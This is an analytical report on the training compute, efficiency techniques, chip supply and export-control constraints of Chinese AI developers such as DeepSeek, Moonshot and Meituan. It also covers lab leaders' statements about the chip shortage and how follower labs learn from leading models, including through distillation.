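| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (April 2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
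| LongCat 2.0 (June 2026) | 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10^25 |

The K3 figure is the least certain because Moonshot has not disclosed the number of training tokens. Cunningham assumed the same number as for LongCat and estimated 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the formula gives. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the token count, since the formula would give 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for 20 trillion tokens and 3.1 × 10^25 for 50 trillion.

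Moonshot says that K3's design and training methods make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. K3 also used about seven times as much pre-training compute as K2, or four times as much if it was trained on only 20 trillion tokens. The progress from K2 to K3 therefore seems to come more from additional compute than from better methods, which suggests that access to chips still matters a great deal.

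Moonshot trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips that Alibaba supplied, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by The Next Web. Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the deal. If Moonshot got as much work out of each chip as DeepSeek got from its H800s, the cluster could have pre-trained K3 in about 37 days, so the report is plausible. The White House says that Moonshot also had access to Blackwell chips in Thailand.

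Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes testing the model on programming tasks with H200s, so the company had access to at least some. According to K3's model card, Moonshot ran one benchmark on H20s instead of the H100s used in the official version, and adapted another benchmark's tasks to the H20. It may have been saving its better chips for training and customers.

These runs are hard to compare with American ones because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter and token counts of their leading models. Epoch AI's estimates for earlier American models range from about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in 2023, to about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. Moonshot may therefore have pre-trained K3 with about as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4, a far weaker model. Better methods and data, along with much more extensive post-training,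 explain some of K3's advantage.

Parameter counts are a poor measure of training compute. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) collects estimates of about 1.5 trillion parameters for some recent Claude and GPT models, about 3 trillion for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and a rumored 10 trillion for Anthropic's Mythos. K3, with 2.8 trillion, would be about as large as some of these. But without the number of active parameters and training tokens, nobody can calculate how much compute the American models took to train.

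### How the models save compute

Some of the techniques behind Chinese efficiency are older than the export controls, and American labs use them too. Others plausibly came from the chip shortage, which commentators often use to explain Chinese efficiency in general.

#### Mixture-of-experts routing

In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores the sub-networks, called experts, for the current token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. V4-Pro's router picks six of 384 experts in each layer, and one additional expert handles every token. K3's router picks 16 of 896.

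This lets a developer enlarge a model without using more compute per token. If LongCat had used all 1.6 trillion of its parameters for every token, its training would have taken 33 times as much compute. The actual saving is smaller, because a model without experts could probably match LongCat's performance with far fewer parameters.

Mixture-of-experts models save computation but need more memory and communication. The chips must hold every expert, including idle ones, and constantly send tokens to one another. Some experts can also become overloaded while others are underused. In V3, DeepSeek addressed this by raising the scores of underused experts in small, fixed steps. Moonshot instead calculates the adjustment directly from the distribution of scores, which reacts faster when the load changes, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

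Google described a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in *GLaM* (2021), ten months before the first export controls, and OpenAI used the mixture-of-experts technique in the open-weight models it released in August 2025. The technique is useful to anyone who pays for compute, so it is not specifically a response to the chip shortage.

#### Low-precision arithmetic

Developers traditionally trained models with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. Shorter numbers take less memory, and many chips process them faster, but rounding errors can build up and spoil the training. With V3, DeepSeek showed that developers could train a very large model with most of the arithmetic in 8 bits if they kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision.

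V4 and K3 store many of their parameters in 4 bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so small groups of parameters share a scaling factor that sets the range of those values. During V4's post-training, DeepSeek repeatedly rounds the experts' parameters to 4 bits so the model learns to work with the rounded values. DeepSeek still keeps a 32-bit master copy and does the arithmetic in 8 bits. The 4-bit format therefore helps mainly when the model generates text, because the chip fetches half as much data from memory as it would at 8 bits. At 4 bits each, K3's parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes, compared with 5.6 at 16 bits.

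American companies also use low-precision number formats. Nvidia built support for 8-bit training into the H100, and OpenAI's open-weight models of 2025 store their experts in 4-bit form. But the technique is especially valuable in China, where fast memory is scarce.

#### Compressed and sparse attention

Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it. The standard design compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation attention requires. The model also stores a record of each earlier token in the KV cache, which can fill a chip's memory when the text is long.

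V4 alternates between two kinds of attention that require less computation. One merges the records of every four tokens, then uses a quick scoring step to select the most relevant merged records (1,024 in V4-Pro). The other merges every 128 tokens into one record and uses all the merged records, about 7,800 for a text of a million tokens. Both also use the last 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words matter most.

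DeepSeek reports that, when processing a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the KV cache that its predecessor V3.2 needs, although V4-Pro has more active parameters. Almost all of the savings come with long texts. DeepSeek began pre-training V4 on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and introduced the selective form of attention only when they reached 64,000 tokens, so the savings come mostly in later training and in inference.

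Moonshot took a different route. In 69 of K3's 93 layers, it replaced standard attention with Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory instead of a record of every token. SemiAnalysis gives the update rule for the memory S at token t as:

S_t = D_t S_(t−1) + k_t u_t^T, where u_t = β_t (v_t − (D_t S_(t−1))^T k_t)

D_t makes the old memory fade. The vector k_t works like an address, and v_t is the information to store there. The model subtracts what the faded memory already holds at that address from v_t, which leaves only the correction, u_t. β_t sets how strongly the model writes that correction. The work per token stays the same however long the text becomes, but a fixed-size memory loses detail, so K3 keeps standard attention in the other 24 layers.

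DeepSeek went further in September 2026 with a 40-layer model that uses a new version of compressed attention in all but two layers (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). DeepSeek says the model is more capable than its predecessor and cheaper to run, and plans to scale up the design.

More efficient attention is probably the best example of a technique that the shortage encouraged. Brendan Burke, a chip analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Fortune that Chinese labs found these methods because they had less compute, while American labs at first used more compute on inefficient ones. This claim is hard to verify. OpenAI published a form of sparse attention in 2019, and leading American labs, which now keep the details of their models secret, may have equally efficient designs.

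#### Multi-token prediction

A model normally learns to predict only the next token. With multi-token prediction, an additional module also learns to predict a later token, which gives the model more to learn from each passage. DeepSeek used the method in V3 and kept it unchanged in V4, where the module predicts one additional token.

The larger saving comes at inference. The module predicts a token in advance, and the main model checks the prediction while it works on the next step. When the prediction is right, the chip produces two tokens after reading the parameters from memory once. DeepSeek reported that 85% to 90% of V3's predictions were right and that the method made V3 generate text about 1.8 times as fast. The method came from research at Meta and elsewhere, and has no particular connection to the export controls.

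#### Working around slow links

The clearest responses to the controls are in how developers manage communication between chips. The H800 had slower links than the H100, so DeepSeek limited each token in V3 to experts on at most four servers. V4 has no such limit. DeepSeek now divides the experts into small groups, and the chips compute with one group while they exchange data for the next. In tests on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as it was with a strong conventional method.

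DeepSeek also calculated how fast the links need to be. For V4-Pro's experts, each gigabyte per second of link speed supports 6.1 trillion operations per second. An Ascend 950 running at its peak of 1,000 trillion would need about 160 gigabytes per second, and anything faster would bring little benefit. Methods like this reduce the disadvantage of slow links but cannot make up for slow processors.

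### LongCat 2.0 and training on Chinese chips

Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators, which makes it the most important test of whether Chinese chips can handle a very large training run. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses an average of 48 billion for each token, from 33 billion for easy text to 56 billion for hard text. With 35 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

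6 × (4.8 × 10^10) × (3.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

Meituan did not name the chip but said it had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham uses this to rule out Huawei's 910C, which has 128, and the 950 series, which has at least 112. That leaves the older Ascend 910B, with 64 gigabytes, or a similar chip from another Chinese company.

Cunningham then estimates how long Meituan's run took. Huawei reported reaching 30% of peak speed in its own training run on about 6,000 Ascend chips. If Meituan matched that, its run would have needed about 1.7 million chip-days, allowing for interruptions, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. Each chip would have averaged about 70 trillion useful operations per second, a fifth of what DeepSeek got from an H800 in 2024.

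Much of Meituan's engineering compensated for its weak chips. Because memory was the main bottleneck, it split the model and data across the cluster in six ways. It also connected the chips in groups of up to 48 machines, which Meituan says made pre-training about 30% faster. The model also stores common token patterns in a 135-billion-parameter lookup table, so it can retrieve some information instead of calculating it.

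Meituan says it finished the run without having to go back to an earlier saved version. This would be impressive with so many chips, but outsiders cannot check it, and Meituan has not published the run's duration, its failure rate or the share of peak speed it achieved. Cunningham finds the account technically feasible and consistent, and notes that LongCat performs below the leading models.

The run is also weaker evidence of China's manufacturing capacity than of its engineering ability. If the chips were 910Bs, many of them may contain processors that TSMC made in Taiwan before it stopped supplying Huawei's intermediary. In that case, Meituan could have trained LongCat on Chinese-designed chips that China could not yet have made in such numbers on its own.

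#### Ascend chips against Nvidia's

Cunningham also modeled how many Ascends it takes to match one Nvidia GB300, a chip of the Blackwell Ultra generation. The answer depends on the task:

| Comparison | Ascend chips per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Peak arithmetic speed | about 5 |
| Inference in practice | 3 to 5 |
| Large-scale training in practice | 8 to 10 |

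Huawei does better in inference because its newer chips are less far behind in memory. By this estimate, the Ascend 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300. Training depends more on arithmetic. It also requires all the chips to exchange updates continually, so one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others.

These results come from a model, and direct measurements could differ. If they are roughly right, most national chip counts overstate Huawei's contribution to training because they calculate H100-equivalents from peak speed. A GB300 equals five Ascends at peak speed but eight to ten in training, so Huawei's chips would contribute only a little over half as much to training as their peak speeds suggest.

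Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days for a training run the size of K3's, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The same number of GB300s could theoretically do it in about five days.

#### What DeepSeek ran on Ascend

DeepSeek announced that it had optimized V4 for Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that the company had used some Ascend chips in training. Neither specified the stage of training. DeepSeek reports testing the code for V4's experts on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, but the version of that code it released is for Nvidia chips.

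DeepSeek trains its models in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which Huawei's Ascend 910C does not support directly. The 950 series does, but Huawei began selling it only in 2026, probably too late for most of the pre-training of V4, which came out that April. DeepSeek therefore probably pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips. Cunningham thinks that DeepSeek and Moonshot both still reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important runs.

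DeepSeek could plausibly run inference for all its paying customers on its Huawei chips if most of them used the small V4-Flash. It has about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, according to remarks to investors attributed to its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Cunningham estimates that they could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran V4-Flash, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if they ran only V4-Pro. Demand from paying customers is perhaps 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The chips could also do much of the post-training, because reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating answers.

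### Compute outside the final run

Before Moonshot trained K2, it tested its training method on a smaller model with 9 billion active parameters and found that some of the values inside the attention layers grew out of control. It developed a fix and tested whether the fix did any harm before starting the full run. Neither the formula nor the $4.6 million figure covers any of this work. Cunningham estimates that a final run may account for a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a new model.

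Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, most of it on experiments and other work rather than the final training of released models. Chinese developers have fewer chips and may have to be more selective about which experiments they run, but they do not publish comparable figures.

If the final run is a fifth of the total, the estimate for training K3 on 50,000 Ascends rises from 49 days to about 245, or eight months of exclusive use. This is why Cunningham thinks a K3-scale program on mostly Chinese hardware would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year. Huawei should make more than enough 950s in 2026, but most have slow memory, and developers also want them for inference.

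Unsuccessful training adds to the computing power needed to develop a model. DeepSeek reports that sudden jumps in the model's error rate repeatedly disrupted V4's training. Returning to an earlier saved version stopped the jumps only temporarily. DeepSeek eventually prevented them by using slightly older parameters to choose the experts. Training this way takes about 20% longer, so the system switches it on only when a jump occurs. DeepSeek does not say how much computation it lost before it found this solution.

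Post-training has also grown far beyond the 5,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. For V4, the company trained more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model to imitate all of them. Moonshot did the same for K3 with nine specialists, covering three fields at three levels of reasoning effort. It also created 51.2 million isolated environments in which its models could practice and take tests. Neither company has published how much compute this took, so the total for V4 or K3 could be several times the figure in the table.

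Chinese developers can avoid some experiments by reading one another's reports. The remaining standard attention layers in Moonshot's K3 use a compression method from DeepSeek's V2, and K3's method for balancing its experts builds on V3's. DeepSeek trains V4 with Muon, a training algorithm that Moonshot had already adapted for very large models. Each company still has to test whether a borrowed method works in its own model, but it can skip many approaches the other has already found don't work.

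## What Chinese developers say about their shortage

Technical reports rarely describe the models that developers would have built with more chips, but lab leaders have discussed this in interviews, at conferences and with investors. They know their constraints better than outsiders do, but they also have reasons to overstate or understate the shortage, depending on the audience.

### Liang Wenfeng in 2024

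DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese business outlet in July 2024 that money had "never been the problem" and that the problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips" (the interview appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*). His hedge fund paid for DeepSeek at the time, so he had no outside investors to persuade.

Liang also gave explanations other than chips. He said that the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation, and that Chinese companies lacked confidence and the ability to organize talented people. He estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the world's best to get the same result, because weaker model designs and training methods doubled the requirement and less efficient use of data doubled it again.

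### The leaked investor meeting

In 2026 Liang raised outside money for the first time and answered investors' questions for about four hours. An unofficial record of the meeting spread online in late July. Fan and Li reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026) that Bloomberg had not verified the record and DeepSeek had not responded. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quotes minutes that the news service Yicai had seen but that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed. The consultancy Momentum Works attached a similar warning to its partial translation, The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026).

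These accounts probably all come from the same leak, so their agreement adds little evidence. The evidence that the meeting took place is stronger than the evidence for the individual figures. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed*, described a "four-hour meeting" with investors on June 18, about five weeks before the leak. Fan and Li's sources also said that DeepSeek had suspended a second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments.

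According to the minutes, Liang attributed all the differences in talent, models and applications between the two countries to computing resources. He put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about one-twentieth of their compute. He said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, and that most of this hardware had arrived in the previous two months. If so, DeepSeek probably pre-trained V4, which it previewed in April, on far less hardware. The full 20,000 would only match the single cluster on which Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3.

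Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. By peak speed, these equal about 8,000 H100s, or two-fifths of DeepSeek's total if Liang included them in his count. Liang reportedly compared them to 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but too generous for training, where the 16,000 would match only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

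Liang also reportedly said that the larger companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. If the record is accurate, the remark about noncompliant chips is more believable than most, because a founder gains little by telling investors that his company can get chips in breach of the rules. His remarks also suggest that DeepSeek's Huawei purchases are a poor measure of how badly it needs chips.

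His claims about cost are easier to doubt. Liang reportedly said that the largest models had about 800 billion active parameters, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one that size even if it spent all its new funding on compute. American labs do not publish the first number. The second can be tested with the formula for training compute, assuming 35 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP

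This is about 51 times the pre-training compute of DeepSeek V3. At V3's efficiency and $2 per chip-hour, the final run would cost about $270 million. If that were a fifth of the whole program's cost, the total would be about $1.4 billion, well below the $7.4 billion DeepSeek had raised. Liang could still be right if he meant buying the chips rather than renting them, or training on much more text. With eight times as many tokens, the program would cost about $11 billion. But he was also asking for money, which gave him a reason to make the task sound expensive.

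Elsewhere in the meeting, Liang blamed a shortage of high-quality hand-labeled data. He said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on labeling. At one point he called labeling too expensive for a company with DeepSeek's capital. Later he said that time, not money or chips, limited how fast the work could expand, because Chinese labs had started only about six months earlier. He expected them to largely solve the problem within a year. These answers are hard to reconcile with his claim that compute explains every difference.

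### Other researchers' accounts

Several of China's leading researchers spoke at a summit in Beijing on January 10, 2026, hosted by Tsinghua University and Z.ai. Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said that American compute "may overall exceed ours by one to two orders of magnitude" (10 to 100 times), according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Outside estimates of the national ratio are close to his lower figure and far below the upper one.

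Lin said American labs put a huge amount of compute into research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its own to meet existing delivery requirements. This would make the gap in research compute wider than the gap in total compute. Lin also thought that scarcity had forced Chinese engineers to design algorithms and infrastructure together, which richer labs had little incentive to do. He still put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic through a fundamental breakthrough within three to five years at under 20%, according to Business Today's *Stretched thin* (2026).

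Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, warned at the same event that the gap might be widening. He reasoned that most American models are closed, so China's success with open models may make it look closer to the US than it is. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tencent, named chip production and software as bottlenecks but said that a shortage of people willing to take big research risks mattered more. News coverage that presents all three as complaining about chips therefore simplifies what they said.

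Tang had just led Z.ai through its stock market listing in Hong Kong (Geopolitechs, *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, 2026). This gave him particular reason to sound confident, which makes his warning more credible. But researchers who hope for state support can also benefit from describing a large gap.

In its technical report on V3.2, a December 2025 update to V3, DeepSeek made the narrower claim that the model had less knowledge of the world than leading closed models because it was trained with fewer FLOP. The company said it planned to scale up pre-training and did so with V4-Pro, so it evidently believed this explanation.

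### Huawei's more confident account

In November 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, predicted an oversupply of computing power, according to Caixin's *Huawei’s Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025). He was speaking to programming contest winners and coaches from more than 30 countries, according to Huawei's *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025). Ren was predicting future supply, so his statement does not contradict the account Lin gave two months later of Alibaba's compute. Huawei also has an interest in persuading customers that they can rely on its chips.

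A year earlier, one of Huawei's chairmen, Xu Zhijun, had presented better system design as a way to work around China's compute shortage, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Rotating Chairman Xu Zhijun* (2024). Liang reportedly took a similar view. According to the minutes, he considered Huawei's 950 SuperPoD comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price, and said the main constraint was how many Huawei could produce.

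Developers prefer other hardware for their largest training runs, even if Huawei's systems are as good as Liang reportedly said. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the Shanghai AI conference where Huawei displayed the SuperPoD, finds that frontier training still relies largely on Blackwell-class chips that developers access through partners abroad.

In a January 2026 discussion on state television, company founder Wang Qian recalled that people used to doubt whether China had the talent to build leading models. According to the summary in Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*, most now accept that it does, although gaps remain in computing power and semiconductors.

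### Money and permission to buy

Chinese developers have less compute partly because of export controls and partly because they spend much less. Alibaba's capital spending was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up 60% from a year earlier, according to Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had forecast $175 billion to $185 billion for the whole year, or about $45 billion a quarter, roughly six times as much. Neither company spends all of this on AI, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Alibaba spends much less on it.

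The start-ups have far less money. DeepSeek's first funding round, a record for a Chinese technology start-up, raised about as much as Alibaba spends in a quarter. The Information (2026) reports that DeepSeek decided to raise the money out of alarm over Anthropic's Mythos. Liang had said two years earlier that money was not the problem, but he now reportedly lists lower investment, along with the chip restrictions, as one of China's disadvantages.

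Z.ai and MiniMax had to disclose their finances when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to its prospectus, Z.ai spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, seven times its revenue. Roughly 70% of that, or about $215 million, went to computing services. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much on research compute that year. MiniMax reported a 2024 loss of about $465 million on revenue of about $31 million, although a large part of the loss was an accounting charge on investors' shares, not money spent.

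The start-ups' prospectuses are better evidence than speeches, because a company that misstates its accounts in one risks legal penalties. They show how much the start-ups paid for compute, but not how much more the start-ups would have bought if the best chips had been freely available.

In November 2025, Tencent told investors that its capital spending for the year would be lower than planned because of the supply of AI chips. It had the money but could not spend it as intended. Access to chips can therefore limit the largest companies more than money does, while a start-up may run out of money first.

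The two limits also affect each other. If the controls force a developer to buy chips that do less work per dollar, its budget buys less compute, and a shortage caused by the controls looks like a lack of money. Investors may also put less into a company that cannot get the hardware it needs.

Liang reportedly also said that China had far too many companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, while the United States had perhaps three. Neither money nor imports would solve this problem, but he expected the field in China to shrink to three or four serious competitors. If the others stopped training their own models, the remaining companies could have more compute even if China gained no chips.

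### Rationing, prices and delays

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026. It said that demand was close to the limits of its capacity and that "Our GPUs are feeling it", according to Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. The statement also advertised the model's popularity, but Moonshot was turning away people who wanted to pay, so the shortage was probably real.

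A sudden rush of customers can overwhelm a company that planned for fewer, even if it faces no import restrictions. OpenAI restricted image generation in March 2025 because demand exceeded its capacity, although it could buy any chip Nvidia sold. A shortage at a Chinese developer therefore does not by itself show that export controls caused it.

In November, DeepSeek's users reported daily limits on free use and a maximum input of about 40,000 characters. Some received a notice that attributed the limits to busy servers. DeepSeek did not announce the limits. Yicai's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) attributes them to a shortage of computing power, based on accounts from those users and an unnamed industry insider. The company may also have been preparing to charge consumers, since a developer had found code for managing quotas on its website,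 along with references to a "coding plan".

Traffic figures make a real shortage plausible. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens in one week on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. That is about 8.5 trillion a day, compared with the 1.1 trillion a day that Cunningham reported for DeepSeek's three leading models in the summer. OpenRouter traffic alone could therefore have used half or more of the 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day that DeepSeek's Huawei chips might be able to process, unless other companies served much of it.

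Chip prices also point to scarcity. Huawei raised its quoted price for the Ascend 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon quoted 20% to 30% more for its next chip. The 950DT now costs almost twice what Epoch AI assumed when comparing it with Nvidia's B300. At that price, it would offer a little over half the B300's memory bandwidth per dollar, unless the B300's price has also risen.

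Higher prices for using the models are harder to interpret. Developers might raise them to ration scarce compute, but *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) attributes the increases to firms seeking more sustainable returns after aggressive price competition. Both explanations could be true, since a company short of chips has little reason to attract customers at a loss.

The strongest statements about delays came after the United States restricted rentals of chips abroad in November 2026. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the schedule for Tencent's next models. His statement carries weight because listed companies have to be careful about what they tell shareholders. Lau also reassured investors that the Chinese chip industry was progressing very fast and that all Chinese companies would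 eventually have to rely on it.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all access to compute abroad, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The company had not lost all access at the time.

Z.ai had already fallen behind on its plan to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. On November 23 it instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models about three or four times as large. One of the newspaper's sources said that the new rule could push the launch of GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later, but that the delay so far was partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation.

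## How followers learn from leading models

If better protection against distillation delayed GLM-5.5, Z.ai must have been relying on American models for part of its training. Distillation is the most disputed way for a follower to benefit from a leader's work, but there are several others, most of them legal and hard to stop.

### Routes from leader to follower

The simplest thing a follower can learn is that something can be done. Without that knowledge, a team has to divide its chips among many ideas, most of which will fail. Once a rival releases a working product, the team knows at least one approach succeeds and can concentrate on finding it.

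Followers can learn methods from published research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and for several years American companies published most of their important methods. They have since become much more secretive. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method. Chinese developers now learn many recent methods from one another's reports instead.

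A follower can see the exact design of an open-weight model and train the model further instead of starting from nothing. DeepSeek largely followed the design of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, when it built its first general language model in 2023. This route matters less now that the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Staff who change employers bring knowledge that papers rarely contain, such as which experiments failed. Yao Shunyu, for example, moved from OpenAI to Tencent, and Wu Yonghui left Google in 2025 to lead basic AI research at ByteDance. But DeepSeek seems to have depended little on such hires. Researchers at the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China.

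Developers can also buy training environments, which are simulated software projects, websites or offices where a model practices tasks and a program checks the results. A supplier that has worked for a leading lab knows which tasks proved useful there, and may sell similar ones to the lab's rivals. There is little public evidence of how much Chinese developers buy this way.

The last route is to train on the outputs of the leader's models. It is the only one that American companies can observe directly, because the requests pass through their servers. This may be one reason it gets much more attention than the others.

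### From o1 to R1

DeepSeek's R1 shows how far a follower can get when the leader discloses only part of its method. When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering. It published charts showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. It also published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning. On AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics exam, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

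OpenAI did not publish o1's training algorithm, data or size. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later and the full R1 in January 2025. Its paper on R1 describes an experiment called R1-Zero, which started from the pre-trained V3 and used no examples of reasoning at all. DeepSeek gave the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. The model attempted each problem many times, and the training procedure scored each attempt against the others:

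A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same problem. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of 16 attempts are correct. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The procedure makes the text of correct attempts more likely and the text of wrong ones less likely. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its reasoning grew longer.

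DeepSeek had published this algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1, as a simplified version of a method that OpenAI published in 2017, so it already had most of what it needed. o1 showed that reinforcement learning on long reasoning works at scale. This narrowed the options, but DeepSeek still had to experiment. It reports that it also tried scoring each step of the reasoning separately and searching through a tree of possible steps, as game-playing programs do. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 used one of these methods, but DeepSeek could not get either to work well.

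The rival explanation is that DeepSeek distilled o1. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In the version of its paper that *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to pre-train V3 included many answers those models had written. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said he could not be certain whether DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models, but other labs' replications suggested the published method was good enough without copying.

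Two other facts support DeepSeek's account. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so it would have been hard to copy in bulk. On the day R1 came out, Moonshot also published a reasoning model trained in a broadly similar way. But DeepSeek could still have used OpenAI's outputs elsewhere, such as in V3's post-training.

### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google popularized distillation in 2015 as a way to make small, cheap copies of large models. The large model is the teacher and the small one the student. For each token, the teacher calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the student learns to match all of them. A developer can do this with its own models, as DeepSeek did when it merged its V4 specialists into one model. A competitor usually sees only the text that the teacher wrote. It therefore trains the student to minimize

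L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where x is the prompt, y_t is token t of the teacher's response, and p is the probability that the student gives to that token. This is the same calculation as in pre-training, but with text from the teacher in place of text from the web.

If the responses contain only finished answers, the student model learns what a good answer looks like. This can replace much of the example writing that a company would otherwise pay people to do at the start of post-training. It is less useful for hard problems, because a student trained only on the final answers to mathematics problems learns little about how to reach them.

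Reasoning traces show how the teacher model divides up a problem, checks its work and recovers from mistakes, often over thousands of tokens. A student model trained on them can skip part of the reinforcement learning it would otherwise need to discover these methods by trial and error. Distillation probably saves the most chip time here, because most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts.

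A stronger model can also grade the student's answers, and its scores serve as the rewards r_i in the formula above. This helps most with tasks whose results a program cannot check, such as writing a clear report. The stronger model replaces human raters, or the separate model that a developer would train to imitate them. Each grade is only a few words long, so a modest amount of traffic with the stronger model can have a large effect on training. The student may surpass its grader on tasks that are easier to judge than to do.

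#### Why it does not replace pre-training

All three methods need a student model that is already capable. DeepSeek showed this in 2025 when it trained several of Alibaba's pre-trained Qwen models on the same 800,000 examples from R1. On AIME 2024, the model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, the one with 7 billion 55.5% and the one with 32 billion 72.6%.

The amount of text is also far too small. The largest campaign that Anthropic has described involved 151 million exchanges with Claude, its family of models. If each produced 5,000 tokens, an assumption that could easily be wrong by a factor of two, the total would be about 0.75 trillion tokens. LongCat 2.0 needed 35 trillion for pre-training. At $25 per million tokens, the list price for text from Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 35 trillion tokens would cost $875 million.

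Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on the 0.75 trillion tokens would take about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, only about 2% of the pre-training compute of DeepSeek V4-Pro. Distillation therefore reduces the compute a follower needs for experiments and reinforcement learning, but the follower still has to do nearly all of the pre-training.

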